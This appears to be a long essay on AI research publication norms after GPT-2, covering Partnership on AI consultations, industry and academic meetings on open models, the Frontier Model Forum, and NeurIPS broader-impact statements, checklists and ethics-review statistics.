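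A sample of 20 gives only a very rough estimate of proportions. If seven of 20 people drawn at random from the whole field had been in one group, a 95% confidence interval for that group's true share would run from about 15% to 59%. The organisers did not draw the 20 at random, and the respondents were apparently people willing to spend an evening discussing this subject with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI. Nobody knows how their views differed from those of researchers who would not have attended.

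The poll found that informed people still held all three views after an evening of working through cases together. The organisers reported no survey from before the dinner, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. The three answers also overlap. A researcher could believe that openness is right in almost all cases, that a review is useful for the rest, and that trusted groups should share whatever fails the review. The disagreement may therefore have been smaller than the division into three camps suggests.

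The consensus on standardisation is more interesting, although it was easy to reach. Someone who opposed all restrictions could accept it, since it applies only if the community decides to have some. A critic of OpenAI might also have hoped that common rules would stop labs from using danger as a pretext, while a cautious lab might have wanted its competitors bound by them. Still, OpenAI had designed its own process for GPT-2 only weeks earlier, and researchers at a dinner it co-hosted agreed that this was the wrong approach.

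### The Partnership on AI's project

Leibowicz and colleagues described the dinner as an early example of the "workshops, dinners, and other rapid-response convenings" that the Partnership would hold. What followed looked more like a research project, with a web page, a questionnaire and, in 2020, a post for a fellow who would interview researchers, run focus groups and hold open discussions. In the job notice, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership on AI said it had so far identified coordination problems and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to responsible publication.

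On its project page, the Partnership on AI gave examples of the coordination problems. A lab delays a release to prepare safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. A conference rejects a paper because the authors withheld their data for safety reasons. A team finds halfway through a project that some of its results are risky, but its funder requires open publication. These examples are better arguments for meetings than the quarrels on Twitter, because such problems can arise without any disagreement about values, when the lab, the conference and the funder each make a reasonable rule without knowing about the others' rules.

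The page also explained why AI researchers couldn't simply copy coordinated disclosure. Someone who learns to make convincing fake video has found a weakness in human eyesight, and there is nobody obvious to report it to. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work, and checking the claims takes time and can lead to complaints of gatekeeping. Even asking around for the right person reveals that the technique exists.

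The Partnership suggested a standing pool of experts. When a researcher or company asked for help with a difficult decision, an organisation such as the Partnership would choose suitable members for the case. These experts would sign strict non-disclosure agreements so that companies need not fear leaks to competitors. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, people from communities that the technology would affect, and science fiction writers, who are practised at imagining things going wrong. Those who followed the advice might earn a stamp of approval.

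Unlike the review board that Stanford researchers proposed in 2022, this pool could have met before OpenAI announced GPT-2. But outsiders would have seen its certificate without the reasoning behind it. Critics who already suspected labs of exaggerating dangers would hardly have trusted such a certificate from the Partnership, whose members included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon. The Partnership could have partly addressed this by publishing the advice once the model was released.

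On the page, the Partnership also suggested ways for researchers to delay a paper without losing credit for a discovery to someone who publishes sooner. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents but later proves that the researchers had written them by the date they published the hash. A conference could also accept a paper and hold it until an agreed day, and the researchers would keep a log of such papers to show to employers.

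In an optionally anonymous questionnaire, the Partnership on AI asked visitors to rate workshops, an online forum and other approaches, and to say which conferences it should attend to host discussions. Such a form mostly reaches people who already care about the subject, but it could at least have shown whether they wanted meetings more than guidance. In 2021 the Partnership explained that it had based its recommendations on its events, small consultations and studies of other fields, and did not mention the questionnaire.

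### Two consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

The Partnership also consulted people outside the labs. On 13 and 20 May 2020 it held two public consultation meetups with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a small non-profit. The institute's staff wrote its *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) from their own analysis and added contributions from the meetups, so a reader can't tell which ideas came from the participants. The report is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks, though it contains a fuller set of proposals than the dinner produced.

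The Montreal AI Ethics Institute made six recommendations:

- Give editors tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected because of their risks.
- Allow longer papers, so that authors can include negative results.
- Build a network of peers who would assess a model's risks and benefits while imagining themselves in different social positions.
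- Require a statement of broader impact at every conference, as NeurIPS had just done.
- Have researchers publish the results they expect, including social effects, before they start.
- Add risk to peer review, with stricter requirements for riskier papers.

The institute sketched a scoring method for peer review. The publisher would list risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5. A reviewer's total would be the sum of each risk's weight times its likelihood score, and the paper's score would be the average of the reviewers' totals. A paper above a set threshold could face rejection, a discussion by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

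The method is simple, but because it adds up the risks, several minor problems can outscore a possible catastrophe. A paper with a slight chance of causing a catastrophe (weight 10, likelihood 1) would score 10, while a paper with five minor, fairly likely problems (each weight 1, likelihood 3) would score 15. The score also leaves out any risk that isn't on the list. The institute admitted that the procedure might wrongly pass a dangerous model, and advised publishers to monitor its error rate and adjust.

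The institute also considered the risks of stricter norms in general. They could disadvantage new researchers in countries with few AI publications, slow the field down, or let a company suppress findings it disliked by calling them harmful. They could also drive risky work into a "black market" where it would escape criticism. The institute thought a black market unlikely because researchers at universities and companies need respectable publications to advance their careers. But respectable publication matters less in machine learning than this assumes, since colleagues will read and use an interesting paper they find online whether or not a conference accepts it.

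To protect against discrimination, the institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for rejecting them. Listing papers rejected as dangerous would create a public catalogue of dangerous ideas, which conflicts with the same report's recommendation to limit attention to harmful material. A confidential list open to auditors might satisfy both aims, but the institute did not discuss the conflict.

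### The white paper of 2021

A year later the Partnership on AI published the project's main product, a white paper titled *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The Partnership had also co-hosted a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020. The white paper covers accidents and unintended effects as well as misuse, and makes six recommendations to three groups.

| Addressed to | Recommendations |
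|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more in papers: the contribution and its motivation, the possible consequences, and the computing used. Make discussion of consequences normal. |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project. Commend researchers who point out harms. |
| Conferences and journals | Judge in peer review how well authors have engaged with consequences. Set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish as they are. |

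Papers report computing power partly because of misuse, since readers can use the figure to estimate what resources someone would need to build a similar model. The Partnership on AI wanted authors to focus on what their own work adds. All research on more accurate face recognition carries the same general risk of surveillance, so a small improvement needs only a short note citing a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a major advance needs a longer discussion.

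The last two recommendations separate questions that the Montreal scoring method had combined. Ordinary reviewers would judge whether the authors had thought carefully about consequences, just as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A different group with wider expertise would decide whether the risks were acceptable in the few papers that reviewers flagged, and would look for ways to publish those papers in some form, perhaps with parts removed or with the code available only to vetted people. The Partnership warned this group not to rely on the authors' own list of risks, because authors would hide the worst risks if they expected disclosing them to prevent publication.

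This careful advice answers an obvious objection to impact statements, but none of the six recommendations calls for a regular meeting of the field. The white paper recommends seminars within institutions and leaves the advisory body and the database of experts for further work. The project had begun with a dinner at which researchers agreed that labs should not each invent their own process. Two years later, the Partnership advised research leaders to start their own reviews and, ideally, to share publicly what they learned.

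Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's work on safety-critical AI, explained on Harris's podcast why it asked for so little (Harris, 2021, *Should all AI research be published?*). She said that a single team that rejects a norm can undermine everyone else's efforts, as a group had done by copying GPT-2. She therefore wanted researchers to agree on a minimum set of standards that they would adopt willingly, with as little extra work as possible. But a standard light enough for everyone to accept may have little effect on the rare project that worries people.

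### What became of the project

The Partnership had presented the white paper as a basis for discussion and asked for comments to inform later versions. Its staff were still working on publication norms in August 2021, according to the notes to a podcast by Byford and Srikumar (2021), *Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar*. The next substantial event was a three-hour workshop for conference organisers, which the Partnership, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held in February 2022. The announcement by CIFAR (2022) said the workshop was intended for 25 to 30 people, including past and present organisers and specialists in ethical review.

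Deborah Raji, who had co-chaired the ethics review for NeurIPS in 2021, told the workshop that many researchers still saw the use of their work as somebody else's responsibility. She said that differences in conference rules made it harder to hold anyone to account, but that conference leaders were now talking to each other more regularly. CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), the workshop's report, offered organisers five main ideas, including practical training for reviewers, awards for work that takes ethics seriously, and rolling deadlines to reduce the rush to publish. The participants' main conclusion was that organisers should continue to meet in forums like this one.

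That December, Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022) made a similar request in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*. They noted that most conferences and journals had yet to start any ethics review. They called for venues where organisers and editors could regularly compare experiences with funders, social scientists, lawyers and policymakers, and suggested an annual workshop on ethics review at leading AI conferences. The eleven authors included Campbell, who had moved to OpenAI, and Aviv Ovadya, who with Whittlestone had proposed regular workshops in 2019.

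In 2019 people were asking what to do about one alarming model before its release. By 2022 the project's organisers were mostly asking how to get thousands of researchers to think about the consequences of their papers. This is easier to organise because papers go through conferences, which have staff and rules. That approach would not have affected GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on its own website.

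The Partnership later returned to individual models with Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a programme that advises companies releasing large models on testing before release, reducing risks and monitoring use afterwards. Its advice varies with the degree of access to the model. As the Partnership had noted in 2021, AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, and a project about research papers covered less of the problem once the most capable models were commercial products.

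The publication project merged into work on conference ethics and model releases more than it failed. It produced guidance and contacts between organisers, but it did not provide a place for people who wanted to take difficult cases somewhere before publication.

### Invited meetings on large models

OpenAI meanwhile continued to consult privately. In October 2020, a few months after introducing GPT-3, it met with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence to discuss what large language models could do and how their widespread use would affect society. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard without saying who said it. BigDATAwire (2021) reported that, apart from the two hosts, the attendees were not publicly known. Four people, including Brundage and Jack Clark, later published a summary.

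The rule makes it easier for an employee to disagree with an employer's policy. It also means readers can't check who was missing, or whether three speakers who agreed all worked for the same company. Brundage and Clark had prominently defended the GPT-2 decision, so people close to OpenAI helped decide what the outside world learned.

From 2023 the invitations increasingly concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. The table sets the meetings beside the two earlier ones.

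| Meeting | Who took part | Subject | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Stanford, October 2020 | Names withheld | Abilities and social effects of large language models | A summary |
| CIFAR, Partnership on AI and Ada Lovelace Institute, February 2022 | Conference organisers, ethics reviewers, researchers | Ethics review at conferences | A report with a list of participants |
| Princeton and Stanford, September 2023 | Speakers from industry, universities and government | Responsible release of open models | A live stream, recording and recap |
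| Columbia Convening, early 2024 | Start-ups, larger companies, non-profit labs, civil society | What "open" should mean in AI | Separate policy and technical reports |
| Partnership on AI and GitHub, April 2024 | 50 people from industry, universities and civil society | Safeguards for open models, and who is responsible for them | An article and a report |

These meetings left a better public record than the 2019 dinner. The Princeton and Stanford event was the most open of the five, since anyone could watch it. Klyman (2023), in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, described it as a chance for experts to share lessons and outline a path forward. At the Columbia Convening, participants discussed which components of a model could be more or less open. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* included a diagram of these components, and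 the organisers were revising the diagram in response to the discussion. This continued Ovadya and Whittlestone's earlier work on distinguishing kinds of release.

The later meetings discussed release, but not whether to release a particular unreleased model. The Partnership on AI and GitHub asked what the companies between a model's developer and its final user could do to reduce risks. The Partnership on AI (2024) hoped that mapping these companies would also suggest new ways to release future models, including in stages. A small workshop at Cornell Tech in March 2024 was even more technical. Its organisers wrote in *Open-Source Generative AI* that they were seeking research questions that academic venues were neglecting, such as how groups that develop models openly could test whether their systems are safe.

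In 2019 the advice was for labs, but by 2024 some of it was for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency that was collecting views on open models. A policy specialist from the agency opened the Partnership's workshop with GitHub. After the Columbia Convening, Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* urged more people to make submissions to the agency. It also recommended comparing the risks of open and closed models to see how much danger openness adds.

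Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long promoted open software, concluded that the "openness community" needed to be stronger and better organised. In Mozilla's *Policy Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, the organisers said they were worried that the growing use of proprietary models would harm innovation, competition and accountability. It is reasonable for allies to meet to sort out their ideas, but agreement among people who mostly favour openness is weak evidence of whether they could agree with a lab that wants to keep its weights private. The TWIML panel, despite its limits, had included both sides.

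### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a standing industry body for companies that develop the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's founding aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice in developing and deploying models, work with governments and outside experts, and support beneficial uses of AI, and they did not include deciding when to publish research.

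The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to the communication channels between labs that Solaiman and colleagues wanted in 2019. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A company that discovered an alarming ability in an unreleased model could use this arrangement to warn its competitors. The Forum publishes technical reports and briefings, but the exchanges between members are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a member has ever raised an unpublished result or whether doing so changed what anyone released.

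Confidentiality is probably necessary to get competitors to talk at all. The Forum's narrow membership is a bigger limitation for publication norms. In 2023 Klyman named five important open models: Stable Diffusion 2, BLOOM, Pythia, Llama 2 and Falcon. Of their developers, only Meta, which made Llama 2, had joined the Forum by the end of 2024. The others were a start-up, an international research collaboration, a volunteer group and an institute in Abu Dhabi. If the Forum's members agreed to withhold something, organisations like these could still publish it, and they would have missed the discussion of why it should be withheld.

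## Workshops at machine learning conferences

Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone wanted their regular workshops to take place at the major AI conferences, where any attendee could join. A similar workshop met at NeurIPS in December 2020 and spent an hour of the day on the publication of language models, but it seems not to have met again. The workshops that did recur covered broader subjects, and NeurIPS came to handle harmful research mainly through rules for authors and reviewers.

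### A poster in 2019

Whittlestone and Ovadya presented their proposal as a poster at the AI for Social Good workshop at NeurIPS in December 2019. "AI for social good" usually refers to projects that use AI for beneficial purposes, and most people presumably came to hear about useful applications. Publication was still not an odd topic to bring, since OpenAI staff had planned to discuss GPT-2 at a workshop on the same theme at ICLR that May.

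The poster condensed their October paper on openness and prudence. To show how strongly researchers favour openness, they cited the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that is not free to read. They listed five questions for the field: what forms a release can take, when each is suitable, how the decision should be made, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for all this. Finally, they recommended building a community with established places for discussion, such as "specific workshops on responsible AI research and publication".

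For comparison, they named two fields that already restrict some results. Specialist organisations in biology classify microorganisms by risk, and dedicated centres in computer security handle information that could be misused. These organisations make decisions or run the procedures for making them. A workshop can't do that, but it can help a field decide what kind of organisation it wants.

### A new requirement for every author

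In early 2020 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, the researchers who run the selection of papers, announced that every submission must include a broader impact statement discussing ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The organisers wanted authors to consider beneficial products as well as "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the question did not apply.

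*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared the NeurIPS broader impact statement with older forms of research oversight. University ethics boards review studies of human subjects before the work starts, and mostly consider harm to the participants. Funders also ask about impact early, but tend to invite applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly all submitting authors about effects far beyond the lab, but only after they had finished the research. At that point they could still change how they released the work or what they studied next, but not the design of the project.

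Prunkl and colleagues hoped that authors would spot some dangers before regulators did, and that other researchers could then work on defences. A large collection of impact statements might also show where researchers agreed and disagreed about risks. But authors might write vague or wildly speculative statements and come to resent the task. A short paragraph by a computer scientist could also suggest that social effects are easy to anticipate, and leave readers feeling safer than they should.

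Carolyn Ashurst, one of the paper's authors, described the requirement's reception in a seminar that the University of Oxford (2021) streamed that March. Many ethicists and technical researchers welcomed it on social media. Many others doubted that technical authors had the right expertise, or that the exercise was meaningful for much of the work at NeurIPS. The chairs had announced the statement before they explained the changes to the review process, and their guidance was so brief that Ashurst and others wrote an unofficial guide.

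The seminar's host raised the common worry that such statements might give ideas to people with bad intentions. Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI suggested that conferences could ask for the statements without publishing them.

The Partnership on AI described the NeurIPS requirement and OpenAI's staged release as two recent pilots in responsible publication, but they were very different. OpenAI made a series of decisions about one model that worried it, while NeurIPS asked thousands of authors to write a paragraph, even though most of their papers raised no concerns.

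### Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research

The dispute over the statement led to the workshop *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* at NeurIPS 2020. Campbell and Ashurst organised it with Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In their abstract, they wrote that existing research norms had failed to address the effects of AI research, and that many questions remained about how to oversee it. They wanted to discuss how concern about harm should change what researchers study and how they evaluate and publish it.

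The workshop met online on 12 December 2020 and lasted nine and a half hours, including breaks. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Campbell (2021) explained why most of that time went to panels. People had already argued at length about impact statements on social media, but she thought social media was "not always conducive to productive disagreement" on such a nuanced issue and that longer, structured discussions might do better. Ovadya and Whittlestone had made a similar complaint about the GPT-2 debate.

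There were six panels of an hour each, and attendees could send comments and questions by text chat. The panels covered:

- ethical oversight in peer review
- harms from AI research
- whether researchers should work on controversial applications, in particular predictive policing, which is the use of software to forecast crime
- responsible publication, with language research as the case study
- ways to anticipate and reduce risks
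- the parts that funders, journals, companies and universities should play

The first panel included Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, who had just run the first ethics review at NeurIPS, and Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and Microsoft, who had argued for impact statements before NeurIPS adopted them. The last panel included Josh Greenberg of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds research; Liesbeth Venema of Nature; and Ben Zevenbergen of Google. The Partnership on AI had complained that funders, publishers and labs make conflicting rules because they don't know about each other's, and this panel included someone from each group.

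Either Ovadya or Whittlestone, who had together proposed such workshops in 2019, was due to speak on the panel on risks. The workshop's own site, NeurIPS (2020), lists Ovadya, while the official conference programme lists Whittlestone in his place. Ovadya also sat on the committee that reviewed the workshop's papers, as did Toby Shevlane, whose thesis describes how machine learning researchers share their work.

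### The panel on language research

NeurIPS's *Responsible publication* (2020) lists five panellists for the hour on language research, chaired by Campbell. Miles Brundage had defended the GPT-2 decision for OpenAI. Bryan McCann had worked at Salesforce, Colin Raffel and Natalie Schluter combined university posts with work at Google Brain, and Zeerak Waseem was at the University of Sheffield. Four of the five therefore knew first-hand how a company handles its models. This made the panel better suited to its purpose than the livestreamed debate of February 2019, in which only OpenAI's two representatives had taken part in the decision under discussion. Neither panel included anyone from a social media platform, a newspaper or the police.

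The organisers posted recordings of the panels, but Campbell's written account lists the speakers without summarising their arguments. It also mentions no vote, joint statement or recommendation, so the panel left no agreed position for labs to cite or for critics to hold them to. Campbell, one of the organisers, called the engagement thoughtful.

She set out her own views at the Oxford seminar less than three months later. She thought researchers should publish most work as openly as possible. The exceptions were results that would help people trying to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it, and she said that identifying these was a matter of judgement in each case.

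Campbell noticed three clusters of people in the debate. One cares mostly about extending knowledge, one is concerned with social justice and the harm that present systems do to marginalised groups, and one worries about the long-term future, including automation and superintelligence. She found that people's views on publication tended to follow from their cluster.

This helps to explain why publication got only one panel. In 2019 the argument had been about strangers misusing a powerful text generator. By December 2020 the organisers also had to make room for people who objected to predictive policing or to datasets built without consent, and who were often worried about a system's intended use rather than its misuse. A single workshop on "broader impacts" could cover all three clusters, but it could spend little time on any one question.

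The call for papers invited work on staged or restricted release and on pre-publication review, among many other subjects. The organisers accepted 15 papers and listed 14 talks. Judging by the titles, none of these was mainly about whether or how to release a risky model. Their subjects included fairness in India, audits of government AI, and the training of ethically responsible researchers. Authors may have had little to say about release, or may have submitted papers on it elsewhere.

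Several papers examined the impact statement itself. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers and offered suggestions in case NeurIPS kept the requirement. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) looked at how authors imagine harm. Ashurst summarised findings from the first statements to appear online. Some authors named concrete ways a system could fail and admitted that their remedies had limits. Others counted a technical advance as a benefit to society, or overlooked the people a system would affect. Some papers on fairness did not mention that fairness methods can have bad effects.

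### Whether a regular workshop followed

The workshop's site shows only the 2020 edition, and nothing seems to have replaced it by December 2022, when Campbell, Ovadya and others called for an annual workshop on ethics review. Campbell and Ovadya would have known if the 2020 workshop had become a series. The big conferences together host dozens of workshops every year, so a session on publication may well have taken place without attracting much notice.

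NeurIPS also scheduled two shorter sessions. The first, a plenary panel on 10 December 2021, was about how researchers could bring ethical practices into their own work. The second, an open discussion of the conference's ethics review on 29 November 2022, was about how the conference handles papers, as the meeting of conference organisers in February 2022 had been.

In November 2020, shortly before the workshop, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, hosted an online symposium on licences that would forbid some uses of AI software in surveillance, media and security. The programme, *Towards Responsible AI in Surveillance, Media, and Security through Licensing* (2020), included a lawyer's talk on licensing data, a session with Ovadya on misinformation, and two sessions in which participants worked on example cases and on how to get people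 to adopt such licences. The symposium dealt more directly with the practical side of release, and was meant to produce a set of licences that developers could use.

A licence of this kind lets a lab publish its code while keeping a legal claim against anyone who uses it for a forbidden purpose. It could restrain a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but it would do little about an anonymous spammer, one of the people OpenAI worried about in 2019.

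The nearest thing to a regular workshop came three years later, when Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) first met at NeurIPS in December 2023. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), it aimed to foster responsible and ethical research on language models and to get researchers to address risks from the early stages of development. The organisers included Sam Bowman, who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. NeurIPS's *Panel on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (2023) lists Stella Biderman, who led the volunteer group EleutherAI, among the panellists.

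SoLaR met at NeurIPS again in December 2024. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), the workshop aimed to highlight new research directions and to get separate communities talking, including people who work on AI safety and people who work on fairness, and technical and policy specialists. Hannah Rose Kirk gave a talk on building evidence about the effects of advanced AI inside the British government (SoLaR, 2024). The third edition moved to the language modelling conference COLM in Montreal in October 2025 (SoLaR, 2025).

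Six of the twelve organisers of SoLaR's 2024 edition had also organised the first one. The case for regular meetings relies on this sort of continuity. But SoLaR is a place to present research. The topics in its *Call for Papers* (2024) begin with security, privacy and bias, and neither of the workshop's two stated goals concerns when or how to publish a risky result.

A similar workshop, ResponsibleFM, met at the Mexico City site of NeurIPS in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) described it as an interdisciplinary forum on ethical and inclusive research into foundation models, and ResponsibleFM (2025) invited ethicists, policymakers and affected communities along with researchers.

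| Year | Workshop and host | Publication a main subject? | Policy experts? | Recurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI for Social Good, NeurIPS | No, but one poster proposed workshops on it | Whittlestone and Ovadya presented | A workshop on the same theme had met at ICLR in May |
| 2020 | Licensing symposium, AAAI | Partly, through terms of use for released software | A lawyer helped to organise it | Apparently not |
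| 2020 | Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research, NeurIPS | One panel of six | Yes, on several panels | Apparently not |
| 2023–2025 | SoLaR, NeurIPS twice and then COLM | No | Yes, and in 2024 it was a stated aim to include them | Yes, three editions |
| 2025 | ResponsibleFM, NeurIPS | No | Invited | Too early to tell |

The two 2020 events that dealt with release did not become a series, but SoLaR, which had a broader subject, did. The reason may be that workshops depend on submissions and young researchers need publishable results. Someone can write a paper every year on bias in language models, but it is hard to write one every year on whether labs should release them. No organiser has explained why the 2020 workshop ended, and the statement that prompted it also lost its original form within months.

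### From the statement to a checklist

In March 2021 the NeurIPS 2021 programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote that they had drawn on authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, perspectives presented at the broader impacts workshop, the practices of other communities, and conversations with researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it.

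This is the clearest evidence that the workshop had any effect, but it is modest. The chairs named the workshop as one of four sources and did not say which idea came from which source. They had also learned the lesson about flexibility from authors, who had many reasons to want less work. One of the chairs, Percy Liang, co-wrote the Stanford review board proposal the following year.

The checklist covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Authors answer questions about their paper with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and may add a short justification. One question asks about possible negative effects, and the chairs' examples included disinformation and surveillance. Authors could put this discussion wherever it fitted, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Answering "no" was not a reason for rejection, and the chairs told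 reviewers to reward authors for being frank about harms.

The requirement had thus become both broader and lighter. In 2020 authors had to write something about society, whereas in 2021 they had to answer a question about it, and a long discussion of misuse now counted toward the page limit. NeurIPS (2026) still tells authors that they need no section called "broader impacts", though they should consider any negative effects. Other conferences adapted the idea. The computer vision conference CVPR, for example, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences (*Atomist or Holist?*, 2022).

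### Ethics review in practice

Ethics review, the other measure NeurIPS introduced in 2020, continued and expanded. In the first year, technical reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Reviewers were not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but NeurIPS could reject it on ethical grounds after this second review. Of the 13 papers that got an ethics review, NeurIPS rejected four and required changes to another seven, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing risks more clearly. According to the chairs' report, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the original reviewers and several layers of chairs all helped assess the four rejected papers.

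In 2021 NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds, and 250 papers received at least one ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the reviews were meant to be "educational, not prohibitive". They recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning.

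| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged or reviewed for ethics | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,400 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted after meeting conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged | Ethics chairs advised rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | None published with the figures |

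Unlike the 2021 figures, those for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for datasets. The 2022 count comes from the 2023 chairs; an earlier report put it at 500. Whichever count is used, NeurIPS has almost never rejected a paper for ethical reasons. In 2020 it rejected four, fewer than one in 2,000 submissions.

The 2021 report gives reason to doubt that reviewers found the dangerous papers, so rare rejection may not mean that few papers are dangerous. As an experiment that year, NeurIPS assigned 882 papers to two independent committees each. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers appeared in both groups. Random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees did better than chance, but they still disagreed on most of the flagged papers.

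The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical problem in about 35% of cases, and only one saw none in about 26%. (These shares are calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues reported.) Late in the process, the chairs ran keyword searches and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, subjects where people worry about misuse.

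Misuse was one of the more common concerns in 2021. Bengio and colleagues described papers on systems that could produce realistic fake text, images or voices for misinformation, and papers whose authors had attacked a publicly deployed system without properly warning the people responsible for it. In some cases, ethics reviewers recommended restricting the distribution of code or data. So outside experts sometimes considered questions of release before ordinary papers were published, which was much of what the 2019 proposals had asked for.

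The overall share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which the 2023 chairs took as an encouraging sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Their own figures (NeurIPS, 2023) make this doubtful. The fall came mostly from the dataset track. In the main track, reviewers in 2022 could flag a paper without naming a concern, and 80 of the 362 flagged papers had none. In 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80 papers, the main track's rate rose from about 2.7% to 3.2%. This rise is also uncertain, because some of the 80 might have had a real problem that the reviewer would have named if asked.

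### Discussing and deciding

Abuhamad and Rheault pointed out that the statement mattered more than any workshop could, because people might regard workshops as niche but the requirement affected all of the more than 9,000 submissions. Researchers who think the consequences of their work are somebody else's responsibility can skip a workshop on publication norms, but they could not submit to NeurIPS in 2020 without writing the statement.

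At the Oxford seminar, Campbell described the same difference as one between two audiences. Conference chairs, editors and funders can change everyone's behaviour quickly by making a rule. Researchers and engineers can change the culture of their labs and put pressure on their employers, but slowly. Gatekeepers who act without the researchers face a backlash, so she wanted to work with both groups at once. The workshop and the statement of 2020 were a small example of this. The chairs imposed a rule, researchers complained, a workshop gave them a day to discuss it properly, and the next chairs changed the rule.

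Prunkl and colleagues gave an example of a rule that existed before a field had agreed on how to apply it. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper on internet censorship that tested access to websites through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. The committee could reject the paper on ethical grounds, but the field had not decided what counted as acceptable. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical problem.

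In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported that people had asked during the review whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone. This was the third year of ethics review, and NeurIPS had already rejected papers on ethical grounds. The chairs hoped to discuss the question with attendees at their open session that November. They also released a first draft of a code of ethics, which NeurIPS adopted the next year.

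The current code covers release, which the original statement did not. Under it, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct first. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner. Authors should also provide licences that set out the intended use of their models and data, and make code and weights accessible for outside scrutiny. The current code does not explain what to do when these aims conflict, so it could be used to support either side of the 2019 argument over releasing GPT-2.

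Possible penalties include revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' employers, but in practice the conference is lenient. NeurIPS (2026) explained in its call for ethics reviewers that only the main reviewers and chairs decide which papers to accept, while ethics reviewers advise them on risks and possible remedies. The programme committee may still reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

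Rejecting a paper also does little to limit access to the work, since many authors have already posted their papers online. A conference can deny authors the credit of publishing there, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student but much less to a company that wants to launch a model.

Conference reviewers have an advantage over a workshop because they can read unpublished papers, but they must keep them confidential and may not discuss them with anyone outside the review. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and authors can make their ethics reviews public only if their paper is accepted. This confidentiality protects people from accusations and avoids advertising dangerous work. But outsiders see few of the decisions, so these can hardly work as the kind of case law that Liang and his co-authors had in mind. The yearly reports give totals and types of problem, but authors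 can't easily learn from these how reviewers would treat a new case.

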